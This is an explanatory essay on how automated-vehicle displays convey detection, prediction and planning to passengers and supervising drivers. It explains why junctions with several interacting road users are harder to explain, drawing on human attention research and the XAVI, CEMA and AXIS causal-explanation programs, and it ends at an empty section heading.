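# How automated vehicles show people their decisions, and why interactions with several road users are harder to convey

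## What an automated vehicle can show and to whom

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, though some require a human on board to supervise. Manufacturers and researchers have fitted these vehicles with displays that show people what the software has detected on the road and what the vehicle will do next. Some displays show images on the windshield, some use a strip of lamps in the cabin or a screen in front of a seat, and some are aimed at people outside. They provide information that a taxi passenger could get by asking the driver. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) gives examples of such questions, including why the vehicle is moving left, whether it has detected the pedestrian ahead and what it will do next.

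Regulators have also begun to ask for general explanations of how automated vehicles work. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The binding regulation is not yet adopted, but it will be unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The rules require clear guidance for users on how a system works and where its limits lie, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. A manual can provide that guidance, but the vehicle needs a display or a voice to explain why it is braking at a particular moment.

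### Supervising drivers and passengers

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart, lists what each level requires of the person in the driver's seat. Up to Level 2, that person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. At Level 3, they must drive when the system prompts them to. At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over.

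SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one person can be a supervising driver on one stretch of road and a passenger on the next. The role also depends on the system's design rather than the person's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching is still the driver. Level 3 falls between these two roles because its user need not watch the road but must stay receptive to requests to intervene and to evident failures, as defined in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025). Legal terms do not always separate the roles either. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, Switzerland's motorway rules use "driver" for a person who need not monitor the road continuously. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the SAE levels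 and what their audiences, including car users, understand and need. A display that reads "Level 3" would therefore leave many people unsure whether they have to watch the road.

A supervising driver is looking for errors and needs information that reveals them early, such as a cyclist who is plainly on the road but missing from the display, or a planned path that cuts a corner. The driver may have only a second or two to act and must also keep watching the road, so any attention the display takes adds risk.

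Feierle, Danner and colleagues (2020) note in *Information Needs and Visual Attention during Urban, Highly Automated Driving* that the passenger of a highly automated vehicle may do other things and no longer serves as the fallback. Information can still help the passenger make sense of a sudden stop, judge how far to trust the vehicle and decide whether to ride in it again. An explanation that arrives three seconds after the vehicle has braked is too late to help a supervising driver but may still suit a passenger.

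### Detection, prediction and planning

An automated car is travelling at 30 km/h along a quiet street, and one pedestrian is standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead. The car's software handles the pedestrian in three stages.

Detection turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser) into a list of objects. A pedestrian becomes an entry with a type, position, speed and usually a degree of confidence. A display can show this as an icon on a map or a frame around the real person, which tells the viewer that the vehicle has detected somebody there.

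Prediction estimates what the pedestrian will do. It typically produces several possible paths with a probability for each, such as a 60 per cent chance that the pedestrian steps off the kerb within two seconds and a 40 per cent chance that they stay put. A display can show the predicted path as an arrow across the road. Its designer has to choose between showing only the most likely path, which hides the uncertainty, and showing both, which doubles the graphics.

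Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. A gentle stop from 30 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 17 metres, which leaves the car roughly one second before it must start to brake. It therefore cannot wait for the pedestrian to act. If the car slows, a display can show the planned path with a stopping point on it, or a line of text such as "slowing for pedestrian".

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the software differently, adding localisation (working out where the vehicle is) and control (turning a path into steering and braking). The three stages here are the ones that involve other road users.

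If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, a passenger who has seen only the frame may think the car braked by mistake. Showing the predicted path would have explained the braking. With a single pedestrian, though, the frame alone is usually enough. The display doesn't state that the car is braking for the marked person, but the passenger can infer it because only one person is marked.

### Displays in the windshield

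A head-up display puts an image in the viewer's forward view, so the viewer does not have to look down. A small projector in the dashboard produces the image, mirrors enlarge it, and the windshield reflects part of the light towards the viewer's eyes. The image appears beyond the glass, at a distance set by the optics. An ordinary head-up display shows the speed or a turn arrow in a fixed position. An augmented-reality windshield display aligns its graphics with real objects, such as a frame around a pedestrian or a coloured ribbon along the lane.

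Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Automotive Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, compare the two types with what they regard as ideal:

| | Field of view (width × height) | Distance of the image | Size of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary windshield type | 6° × 2° | under 4.5 m | under 4 litres |
| Augmented-reality type | over 13° × 5° | over 7 m | under 10 litres |
| Ideal | over 20° × 10° | over 20 m | under 3 litres |

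Elsewhere in their review, Zhou and colleagues give 10 degrees as the typical width of an augmented-reality display. They want at least 20 so that the image can span the vehicle's own lane and half a lane on either side, 7 metres in all. At a distance of 20 metres, a 20-degree image works out to about 7 metres wide and a 10-degree image to 3.5, a single lane. A pedestrian on the pavement and a car in the next lane would both fall outside the narrower image. A wider image needs larger mirrors, and there is little room for them under a dashboard. Waveguides, thin glass plates that carry light inside them and release it over a wide area, may solve this problem, but Zhou and colleagues still see obstacles in manufacturing and colour.

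The viewer's eyes also have to be in the right place to see the whole image on a head-up display. *What's the hold up with heads-up?*, a 2021 article from the optics society SPIE, calls this region the eyebox. Widening the eyebox narrows the field of view, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues give 90 by 60 millimetres as the usual minimum, and the chip maker Texas Instruments (2016) warns that moving the head sideways by more than 40 millimetres takes one eye out of the box. Someone in the neighbouring seat is far outside it. Pierre-Alexandre Blanche, an optical scientist at the University of Arizona, told SPIE that passengers might one day see their own information across the whole windshield, but he corrected himself from "technically" possible to "theoretically" possible. The display with the most exact graphics therefore serves the driver's seat, but passengers in driverless taxis often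 sit in the back.

Even inside the eyebox the alignment can slip. If the eye moves sideways by a distance *s*, a graphic whose image lies at distance *V* slides across an object at distance *D* by

*s* × (*D* − *V*) / *V*.

Texas Instruments (2020) works through a case with an object 25 metres away and an eye movement of 10 centimetres. The graphic shifts by 1.2 metres if the image is at 2 metres, but by only 10 centimetres if the image is at 13 metres. The company sells projector chips for these displays and argues for long image distances, but its figures agree with the formula. A shift of 1.2 metres can move a frame from one pedestrian to the person standing beside them. Tracking the viewer's eyes can correct the error, but it adds cost, and the adjustment lags behind the head movement.

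Head-up displays are also limited in depth. Current ones have a single image plane, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but road users are at different distances. A graphic that matches a car 20 metres ahead will appear to be behind a cyclist at 8 metres. Laboratories have built displays with two planes, one at 2 metres for speed and similar data and another adjustable between 8 and 24 metres.

This optical work doesn't guarantee that the viewer notices the road behind the image. SPIE describes a simulator study by Nayara de Oliveira Faria of Virginia Tech, in which people read text on a head-up display while following a car that suddenly braked. They crashed into the car even though their eyes never left the road. The result matters for drivers who supervise the vehicle, whereas a passenger who doesn't notice the brake lights ahead only misses a piece of information.

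### Light bands, screens and external displays

A light band is a strip of lamps in the cabin, often along the base of the windshield, that lights up in the direction of a detected road user. It needs no eyebox, because everyone who can see the strip can see the signal, even from the corner of the eye. A lit segment shows a direction, and its colour or brightness might add urgency, but it leaves out distance, the type of road user and any path. Two people in the same direction share one segment. The direction also depends on where the viewer sits, so passengers can read it only roughly. By the formula above, if a lamp one metre ahead lines up with a pedestrian 20 metres away for one viewer, it points about 13 metres to the side of that pedestrian for a viewer sitting 70 centimetres to the left.

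A screen on the dashboard or a seat back usually shows a drawn scene from above or behind the vehicle, with other road users as icons. The scene can include road users behind the vehicle or hidden by its pillars, show predicted and planned paths at full length, and fit text. Robotaxi services rely on such screens. However, the viewer has to match each icon to a real object by looking back and forth and mentally rotating the picture. This is trivial with one pedestrian on an empty street but takes effort with a row of similar cars, and icons can crowd each other on the small screen.

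External displays are lamps, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle. Anyone with a line of sight can see them, in daylight if they are bright enough, but text must also be close enough to read. A display cannot be limited to one person, so a cyclist on the far side can also see a sign that invites a pedestrian to cross, and may think it is meant for cyclists too. Rules remain unsettled even for the simplest version, a marker lamp showing that a vehicle is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects reports of the UN forum's sessions, records that delegates were still exchanging views on such lamps in March 2026.

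### What the displays should change, and how studies measure it

Situation awareness means noticing what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For someone in an automated vehicle, the situation includes the vehicle itself. Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented taxi ride in heavy rain. A spoken assurance that the taxi can cope does not satisfy a nervous mother, but she relaxes when a screen shows every vehicle the taxi has sensed and where each will go next. Her son, who is learning to drive, also likes the display but asks why the taxi is changing lanes, and he needs a sentence explaining that a left turn is coming. The story is not evidence that such displays work, but it shows the difference between knowing what will happen and knowing why.

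Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Omeiza and colleagues describe how people who trust a capable system too little leave it unused, while those with too much trust use a system beyond its scope. A display that raises trust in a poor system therefore does harm, most directly to a supervising driver, who may stop watching.

Mental workload is the mental effort that a task or display demands. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Many studies average the six ratings, which can hide a large change in one of them. If a busy display raises a passenger's mental demand rating by 30 points out of 100 and changes no other rating, the average rises by only 5.

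Many studies measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In its common form, people rate ten items from 1 to 7. The items cover the demand that the situation makes on their attention (*D*), the attention they have to give (*S*), and their understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). Because the ratings are self-reported, a display can improve the score of a person who has misread the scene entirely, either by making them feel better informed, which raises *U*, or by making the scene feel calmer, which lowers *D*. The main alternative is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the picture, and ask people questions such as where the cyclist was and what was about to happen. Researchers can check these answers against the simulation to see whether people understood the scene correctly.

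Similarly, trust questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, but not whether that trust is calibrated to the system's ability. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I can rely on this system". To measure calibration, an experimenter has to vary how well the vehicle drives and check whether trust rises and falls accordingly.

Even in a simple scene, a passenger can feel informed and still misunderstand the car's decision. Suppose the car on the quiet street brakes because a traffic light has changed, while its display draws a frame around the pedestrian at the kerb. The passenger concludes that the car stopped for the pedestrian, finds this sensible and rates the display as very clear. Asking the passenger whether the car would have braked with nobody standing there would expose the error.

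## Why several road users at once are harder to explain

In a country where traffic drives on the right, an automated car is waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left into a side street. An oncoming car is approaching in the lane it must cross, and a cyclist is riding beside that car, close to the kerb. A pedestrian is standing at the crossing over the side street. The turn crosses all three paths, so the automated car can go only if each of them leaves room. Its passenger wants to know why it is waiting or, a moment later, why it has started to move.

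On the quiet street with one pedestrian, a frame around the person was usually enough to explain the car's decision. At the junction, the passenger sees three frames, and the car could be waiting for any one of those road users or some combination of them. Research on traffic prediction and human attention gives several reasons to expect this decision to be harder to explain, some better supported than others.

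### The number of combinations

If each of the three other road users can either keep going or give way, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint futures, where a joint future is one combination of what they all do. With *N* others and *m* options each, there are *m*^*N* joint futures, so six others with two options each give 64.

The number of pairs that might affect each other grows more slowly. With *N* other road users and the automated car, there are *N* + 1 parties, which form *N*(*N* + 1)/2 pairs. That makes 6 pairs with three other road users and 21 with six.

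Developers of prediction software face the same growth. *JFP* (2022), which presents a method for predicting joint futures, gives the number of combinations as the number of options per road user raised to the power of the number of road users. *FJMP* (2022) notes that choosing among all the combinations soon becomes intractable, and its method produces just six joint futures for a whole scene. Developers can also limit the number of road users. The models in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) handle eight at a time, which already allows 256 combinations with two options each.

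A passenger doesn't have to go through all eight futures, though, because the automated car turns only in the one where all three road users give way and waits in the other seven. The rule "it goes when all three give way" covers every case, and the rule for six other road users is no more complicated. So the number of futures alone is a weak argument that several road users are harder to explain, because a display could show far more than a viewer needs to understand. The number becomes a problem when the passenger also wants to know why some futures are likely and others aren't.

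### Each road user acts on what the others do

The oncoming driver may hold back to let the automated car through, but only if she expects it to clear her lane. If the pedestrian steps onto the crossing, the automated car would have to stop halfway and block the driver's lane, so the driver would have no reason to wait. The driver's car hides part of the junction from the cyclist, who uses whether the driver slows down to decide what to do. The pedestrian is watching whether the automated car creeps forward, and the automated car bases its own move on what it predicts all three will do.

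Suppose the display draws a predicted path for each of them, with arrows showing the oncoming car and the cyclist going straight on and the pedestrian crossing. Even if all three arrows are correct, the passenger will conclude that the oncoming driver refuses to let the car in, when she would have stopped if the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb. The display doesn't show that her decision depends on what the pedestrian does.

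Adding probabilities to the arrows does not repair this. Say the oncoming car gives way half the time, and so does the cyclist. The chance that both give way depends on how the cyclist responds to the car:

| What the cyclist does | Oncoming car gives way | Cyclist gives way | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no notice of the car | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Slows whenever the car slows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
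| Rides past when the car slows, hangs back when it doesn't | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The arrows and their percentages are identical in every row, but the automated car gets a gap half the time in the middle row and never in the last. Separate predictions for each road user therefore can't always explain the car's decision, however well a display draws them.

Researchers call separate predictions marginal. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, writes them as a product, *p*(*s*₁)*p*(*s*₂)…*p*(*s*ₙ), where *s*ᵢ is the future path of road user *i*. This product is the top row of the table. A joint prediction, *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), can represent all three rows. Engineers want joint predictions for the vehicle's own planning because, according to *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), they reduce the risk that the software predicts conflicting actions for different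 road users. The type of prediction also limits what a display can show, because software that predicts each road user separately has no record of the link that the passenger is missing.

The automated car's own plan also makes these interactions harder to explain. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which the car's plan depends on its predictions of other road users, while its planned movement changes what they will do. If the car creeps forward and the pedestrian therefore stays put, the arrow for the pedestrian was partly a prediction about the car. The models in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* build up such reactions in small time steps, generating a short movement for every road user at each step based on what all of them have done so far. The finished paths reflect many small adjustments, but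 a viewer can't tell from the paths alone who adjusted to whom.

Influence between real road users is often simpler than this. When it runs in only one direction, a short sentence can convey it, such as "the oncoming car is stopping because the pedestrian is staying put". Prediction researchers rely on similar simplifications. *FJMP* lets a road user influence several others and respond to several, but its graph of influences has no loops. *JFP* includes a version that concentrates on the links between the automated vehicle and each other road user. At the junction, those are three of the six links. The links that get less emphasis include the cyclist's response to the oncoming car, which is the only thing that differs between the rows of the table.

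### When two road users are each enough

A natural way to find the cause of a decision is a counterfactual test, which means imagining the scene without one of the road users and asking whether the vehicle would still have done the same. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, an explanation program built around a driving simulator. AXIS includes a command for this test that deletes one vehicle and runs the scene again.

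Let the oncoming car drive past, so that only the cyclist and the pedestrian are left at the junction. The test then gives these results:

| What the two do | Automated car, as things are | Without the cyclist | Without the pedestrian | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep going | Waits | Waits | Waits | Turns |
| Cyclist stops, pedestrian crosses | Waits | Waits | Turns | Turns |
| Both stop | Turns | Turns | Turns | Turns |

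The test works when only the pedestrian is in the way. When both road users keep going, each alone would have made the car wait, so removing either one changes nothing and the test finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A display that highlighted only the road users who pass the test would highlight nobody, even though the passenger could see two people in the way. Removing both at once reveals the cause, but the program then has to test groups as well as individuals. Counting individuals, there are 7 combinations to test for three road users and 63 for six.

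The test also fails when the cyclist and the pedestrian both stop and the car turns, because deleting a cyclist who has already given way makes no difference to the car. To find out whether the cyclist mattered, the program has to keep the cyclist in the scene and change the cyclist's behaviour, which AXIS can do with a separate "what if" command. The car would have waited if either of them had kept going, so "Turning because the cyclist stopped" is true but only half of the explanation.

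Some of this difficulty comes from asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose the cyclist will be out of the way in two seconds and the pedestrian in six. The car would still wait six seconds without the cyclist, but only two without the pedestrian. The pedestrian therefore accounts for the length of the wait, even though removing either person alone would not have prevented the stop. "Why are we still here?" can have a clear answer even when "Why did we stop?" does not. Programs can also avoid the problem by comparing many simulated versions of the scene instead of removing one road user from a single version. CEMA, a program presented in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), does this. The explanation is still hard to word, because the true answer to a simple question has to include both people and how their actions combine.

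### What people can follow

Tracking three moving road users is easier than it sounds. In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten identical crosses on a screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students kept their eyes on a square in the centre and pressed a key if a target briefly turned into a solid square. Even with five targets they responded correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, though individual students' miss rates ranged from 6 to 28 per cent.

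A second experiment, with 11 graduate students, used four targets among eight crosses that moved faster and stayed close together. The students identified 87 per cent of the flashes on targets. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a person whose attention moved from one target to the next would have identified about 40 per cent at most. They concluded that people can follow several objects at the same time.

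Later researchers doubted that the number of objects people can track is fixed. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) argued that people divide a limited resource among the objects. According to *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, their participants could follow eight objects with 94 per cent accuracy if the objects moved slowly enough, and the highest speed they could cope with fell smoothly as the number of objects rose. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, adds that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit. The number of road users a passenger can follow therefore depends on how fast those road users move and where they appear in the passenger's visual field.

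The closest of these experiments to a car ride is Lochner and Trick's *The Effects of Task Load and Vehicle Heterogeneity on Performance*. They asked 48 drivers in a simulator to track four of eight vehicles that kept changing lanes on a motorway for 30 seconds. The drivers kept track of about three of the four. They did better when the simulator controlled their own car, which put them in a position similar to a passenger's. Giving the vehicles different colours helped only in that condition. The drivers were about 20 years old on average, and older people can track fewer objects.

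Remembering which object is which is harder than following the objects as a set. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on motion perception, puts the limit at three or four objects as a set, or one or two if the viewer must also remember which is which. This may be easier at the junction, where a cyclist and a pedestrian look different, than on a seat-back screen showing a row of identical car icons.

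### What people can relate and imagine

A passenger can know where the three road users are without knowing how their actions combine. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many variables people can relate. They gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, rain might slow traffic more at night than by day, and road type would be a third variable if that difference were larger on motorways. The academics had to complete a description to match the graph. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three variables and four, and with five the academics did no better than chance. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" was a typical comment on the four-variable problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too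 much information?* (2005).

Three road users and the automated car make four parties, but that does not necessarily put the junction at the human limit. Halford and his colleagues chose problems that people could not easily break into parts, whereas a passenger can work out why the car is waiting by checking the oncoming car, then the cyclist, then the pedestrian, until one is in the way. The limit should matter only when the passenger has to understand how the road users affect each other, as when the cyclist reacts to the oncoming car. Even this is an inference, because the study tested people with bar graphs rather than traffic.

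The limit may also be lower than four. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds, most with only four bars. Four bars form six pairs, as do the parties at the junction. Each graph contained something absurd, such as a child who shrank between the ages of 10 and 12. Between 44 and 58 per cent of viewers missed the absurdity when the bars that revealed it stood apart, compared with 0 to 32 per cent when those bars were next to each other. But the viewers were looking for anything interesting. A passenger who asks why the car is waiting has a narrower question, so the relevant pair should be easier to find.

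Placing things side by side guides comparison, but an augmented-reality windshield display has to leave each graphic on its road user, so it cannot move the pedestrian next to the cyclist. Boger and Franconeri mention connecting lines and similar colours as other cues, which a display could use to link two road users wherever they are.

Anticipating what the three will do next requires imagination. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) reports nine experiments in which 313 people watched animated objects and then imagined the motion continuing up to a set point. They did this accurately with one object. With two, their answers fitted a model in which people move one object at a time, and even very strong cues that the objects belonged together reduced the effect without removing it. The co-author Tomer Ullman told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the limit they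 found was one object. A passenger can see the road users at a junction but has to imagine their movements over the next few seconds unless a display shows them. Displaying predicted paths might therefore spare the passenger from imagining three movements in turn.

Nobody in these experiments had to explain an automated vehicle's decision, so at most their ranking of which tasks are harder applies to passengers. A passenger can probably follow three road users without much trouble, but is more likely to struggle to imagine their next moves and relate them to each other. With six road users, following them becomes difficult too.

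### Little time and little space

A car that starts a left turn from rest and accelerates at a gentle 2 metres per second squared covers 16 metres in four seconds, about enough to clear the junction. A complete explanation might read "Turning now because the oncoming car and the cyclist are stopping and the pedestrian is waiting". At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a passenger needs four seconds to read those 16 words, about as long as the turn itself.

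The wait before the turn can last much longer, and a passenger can also read the explanation afterwards. Lack of time is therefore mainly a problem for supervising drivers and for moving graphics, which disappear as the scene changes. Jiang and colleagues point out that people can look again at a still picture, whereas an animation often moves on before they have understood it. They also note that animations tend to make people overestimate how much they understand. Moving arrows on a windshield may have the same effect.

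Display space is also limited. If the oncoming car is 50 metres ahead of the viewer and 3.5 metres to the left, and the cyclist is 40 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, they appear about 4 and 9 degrees left of straight ahead, close enough for their labels to overlap. The pedestrian, 8 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left, appears about 51 degrees to the left. Even the 20-degree image that Zhou and colleagues want for windshield displays reaches only 10 degrees to either side, so it would leave out the pedestrian, who may be the one the car is waiting for.

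The number of graphics also grows with the number of road users. With a frame and two possible arrows for each road user, plus one planned path, three road users need 10 graphics and six need 19. Lines between all the pairs would bring the totals to 16 and 40. The planned path crosses the path of every road user that the car has to wait for, so the picture is most crowded where the passenger needs to look. A screen that shows the junction from above separates the paths better and has room for the pedestrian, but the passenger must then match the icons to the people outside.

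### When the others can be left out

A sceptic could accept all of this but argue that it seldom matters, because usually only one or two road users determine what the vehicle does and the display can leave out the rest. This argument has some support from Gyevnar and colleagues' simulated driving scenes, where CEMA picked out the right causes even with many other vehicles present. Its explanation for one lane change was simply that the vehicle in front was slower and braking. Halford gives another reason to simplify, warning that people with too many variables to consider may simplify the task by leaving some out, and so make the wrong decision. If passengers are going to ignore part of the scene anyway, it would be better for the display to choose which part.

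Simulated scenes selected by researchers can't show how often mentioning only one or two road users is enough in real traffic. AXIS, for example, was tested on ten scenarios with no more than five vehicles in each. However, an explanation can safely leave out a road user if the vehicle would have made the same decision whatever that person did. Once the cyclist at the junction has stopped and the oncoming car has passed, only the pedestrian matters, and one frame with the words "waiting for pedestrian" explains the whole decision.

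Shared causes need more care. While the cyclist and the pedestrian are both in the way, the display can leave out either of them but not both, so it has to check again after each omission. If it leaves out the pedestrian and shows "waiting for cyclist", and the cyclist is gone two seconds later, the passenger waits another four seconds with no visible reason and may think the car is stuck. Naming the pedestrian, who will clear last, avoids this.

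Leaving people out of an explanation works less well when they influence each other. The oncoming driver is stopping only because the pedestrian has stayed on the kerb. If the explanation omits the pedestrian, who seems irrelevant to the turn, the driver's stop looks like luck. The turn also depends on everyone giving way. "The way is clear" will satisfy many passengers, but it leaves out that the way stays clear only as long as three people keep doing what the software expects.

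A supervising driver also cannot tell from a display why it leaves out a road user. If the cyclist has no frame, the software may have judged the cyclist irrelevant or failed to detect the cyclist at all.

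## Programs that work out which vehicles caused a decision

Before a display can name the road users that caused a decision, software has to identify them. Planning software doesn't do this, because it outputs a path rather than a list of reasons. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have written three programs that look for the reasons by simulating what else could have happened. XAVI compares the vehicle's manoeuvre with one it could have made instead. CEMA simulates many versions of the scene and looks for factors that correlate with the decision. AXIS uses a language model to choose what to simulate.

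### Comparing the manoeuvre with an alternative

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI using the example of a lane change. An automated car is driving in the right-hand lane when another car cuts in from the left and slows down. The automated car then moves to the left lane. A passenger who asks why it changed lanes usually wants to know why it didn't carry straight on, so XAVI explains that going straight would probably have taken the car longer to reach its goal, because the car in front will probably turn off to the right.

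XAVI works out which vehicles caused a decision from the records of a planner called IGP2. The planner estimates where each other vehicle is heading and which paths it might take, then runs many short simulations. In each one, it samples a goal and a path for every other vehicle, tries a sequence of manoeuvres for its own car, and scores the result on travel time, smoothness and collisions. The best-scoring manoeuvres become the plan.

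From these records, XAVI calculates how the drive would probably have ended under the alternative manoeuvre. It then subtracts the alternative's average scores from those of the real plan and mentions the largest differences as effects, such as a slower trip. To select which vehicles to mention, it checks how much the car's choice of manoeuvre depends on what each vehicle does. It leaves out any vehicle that doesn't affect the choice.

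This check fails when the planner has predicted only one path for a vehicle, because there is then nothing to vary. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest rerunning the planner with one vehicle removed at a time, which they consider more robust but possibly computationally demanding. This is the remove-one test, which finds no cause at the junction when the cyclist and the pedestrian are both in the way.

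XAVI can give shorter or longer explanations. For the lane change, the short version gives one effect (a slower trip) and one cause (the car in front). Longer versions add that the ride would have been jerkier, or that another vehicle was also about to turn right. Gyevnar and colleagues write that detail makes an explanation more informative but that "longer explanations become more difficult to comprehend". They did not test this on readers. When the planner's developers explain the same scene, they mention only the car that cut in, so including the other vehicle seems to make the explanation longer without adding much.

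XAVI's other test scene is closer to a multi-vehicle interaction. The automated car needs to turn right onto a priority road. A car approaching from its left stops, which makes sense only if the driver wants to turn left and is giving way to an oncoming car. The automated car uses the pause to make its turn. To explain why the car didn't turn left instead, XAVI generates the statement that it would have "not reached the goal because vehicle 1 likely turns left". A left turn would actually have missed the goal because it led the wrong way, and Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that vehicle 1 isn't directly responsible. The explanation also omits the oncoming car, which created the gap by making vehicle 1 stop.

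IGP2 also samples each vehicle's path separately and keeps it fixed during a simulation. XAVI therefore has no record of one driver reacting to another and could not report that the oncoming driver at the junction is stopping because the pedestrian has stayed on the kerb.

### Ranking causes across many simulations

CEMA uses the same planner but doesn't rely on a single comparison. Asked why the car waited at the junction, it would go through these steps:

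1. It rolls the scene back a few seconds, to a moment when the car had not yet decided to wait.
2. It simulates 100 continuations from that moment. The other road users may behave differently each time, and likely actions come up more often than unlikely ones.
3. For each continuation it records whether the car waited. It also records what each road user did as a set of yes-or-no features, such as braking, stopping or moving more slowly than the car.
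4. It fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from weighted features, and ranks the features by their weights.

The method explains the decision by the features that correlate most strongly with waiting. It follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, which holds that people pick causes in much the same way, by imagining alternatives close to what really happened and noticing which factor correlates with the outcome.

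CEMA finds reasons about goals separately, by dividing the simulations into those with the action and those without it and comparing their average travel time, comfort and collisions. For the lane change, this comparison gives the shorter trip as a reason, and the regression gives the slower, braking car in front. A passenger may need both reasons to understand which vehicle would have caused a delay and why the automated car changed lanes instead of braking.

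CEMA analyses the time before an action separately from the time after it starts. A vehicle's speed can count in favour of a manoeuvre at one moment and against it at another, and averaging over the whole period would cancel out these effects. In the lane-change scene, CEMA ranked both the other car's higher speed when it cut in and its lower speed afterwards as causes.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes: the lane change, the right turn, a roundabout and a merge into a queue. In all four, the causes it found agreed with the explanations given by the planner's developers. In the merge, an approaching driver stops short of the queue and leaves a gap for the automated car. CEMA ranked that driver's stop as the main cause and also identified the stationary car at the head of the queue. If that car moved off, the queue would move, and the driver would have no reason to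 leave a gap. CEMA can therefore find at least some causes that act through another road user.

The researchers then added vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scene and 16 in the right turn and the merge. The roundabout had room for only a few. With 20 vehicles, CEMA had 180 features to rank and still put the original causes at the top. This is good evidence that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles, but weaker evidence about how it handles dense interactions, because the researchers kept the automated car's behavior the same and most of the added vehicles had no influence on it.

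### When either road user would have been enough

A simplified version of the junction shows why many simulations help. Suppose the automated car waits if the cyclist, the pedestrian or both come. The software gives each a 50 per cent chance of coming, independently of the other. The car then waits in three of the four equally likely cases. It always waits when the cyclist comes, and half the time when the cyclist doesn't.

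With *C* for "the cyclist comes" and *W* for "the car waits", the correlation between the two is

(*P*(*C* and *W*) − *P*(*C*)*P*(*W*)) / √(*P*(*C*)(1 − *P*(*C*)) × *P*(*W*)(1 − *P*(*W*)))

= (0.5 − 0.375) / √(0.25 × 0.1875) ≈ 0.58.

The pedestrian's correlation is the same, so both road users count as causes, although the remove-one test identifies neither. The same reasoning applies to CEMA, although it ranks regression weights rather than correlations.

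The credit depends on what the software expected, however, and not only on who turned up:

| What the software expects | Cyclist's correlation with waiting | Pedestrian's correlation with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Each comes half the time, independently | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Cyclist 10%, pedestrian 90%, independently | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Each comes half the time, always together | 1 | 1 |
| Each comes half the time, never together | Undefined | Undefined |

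If the cyclist and the pedestrian both come and block the car equally, a display with room for one cause would name the pedestrian under the expectations in the 10-and-90 row, because the software had given the pedestrian a higher probability of coming. In the bottom row somebody always comes, so the car waits in every simulation. The method finds no cause because it has no simulation without a wait for comparison.

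Correlation can also make a bystander look like a cause. If a dog walker always follows the pedestrian but never leaves the pavement, the dog walker's correlation with the wait is as high as the pedestrian's. IGP2 avoids this problem because it samples each vehicle's behaviour separately, but for the same reason it can't produce the two bottom rows of the table. A planner that predicts road users' behaviour jointly could produce them, but it would need a way to tell the pedestrian from the dog walker.

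To test the effect of wrong predictions, Gyevnar and colleagues gradually flattened the probabilities until every predicted goal and path was about equally likely. The weights of the causes barely changed, which suggests that wrong probabilities have little effect on them in similar scenes. The result doesn't cover paths that the planner never considered, because those paths can't appear in any simulation. IGP2 predicts at most three paths for each vehicle.

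They also varied the number of simulations and report that CEMA found the right causes even with few. Using few would be riskier at the simplified junction. With only five, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) that the car waits in all of them, which leaves no different outcome to compare.

### How people rated CEMA's explanations

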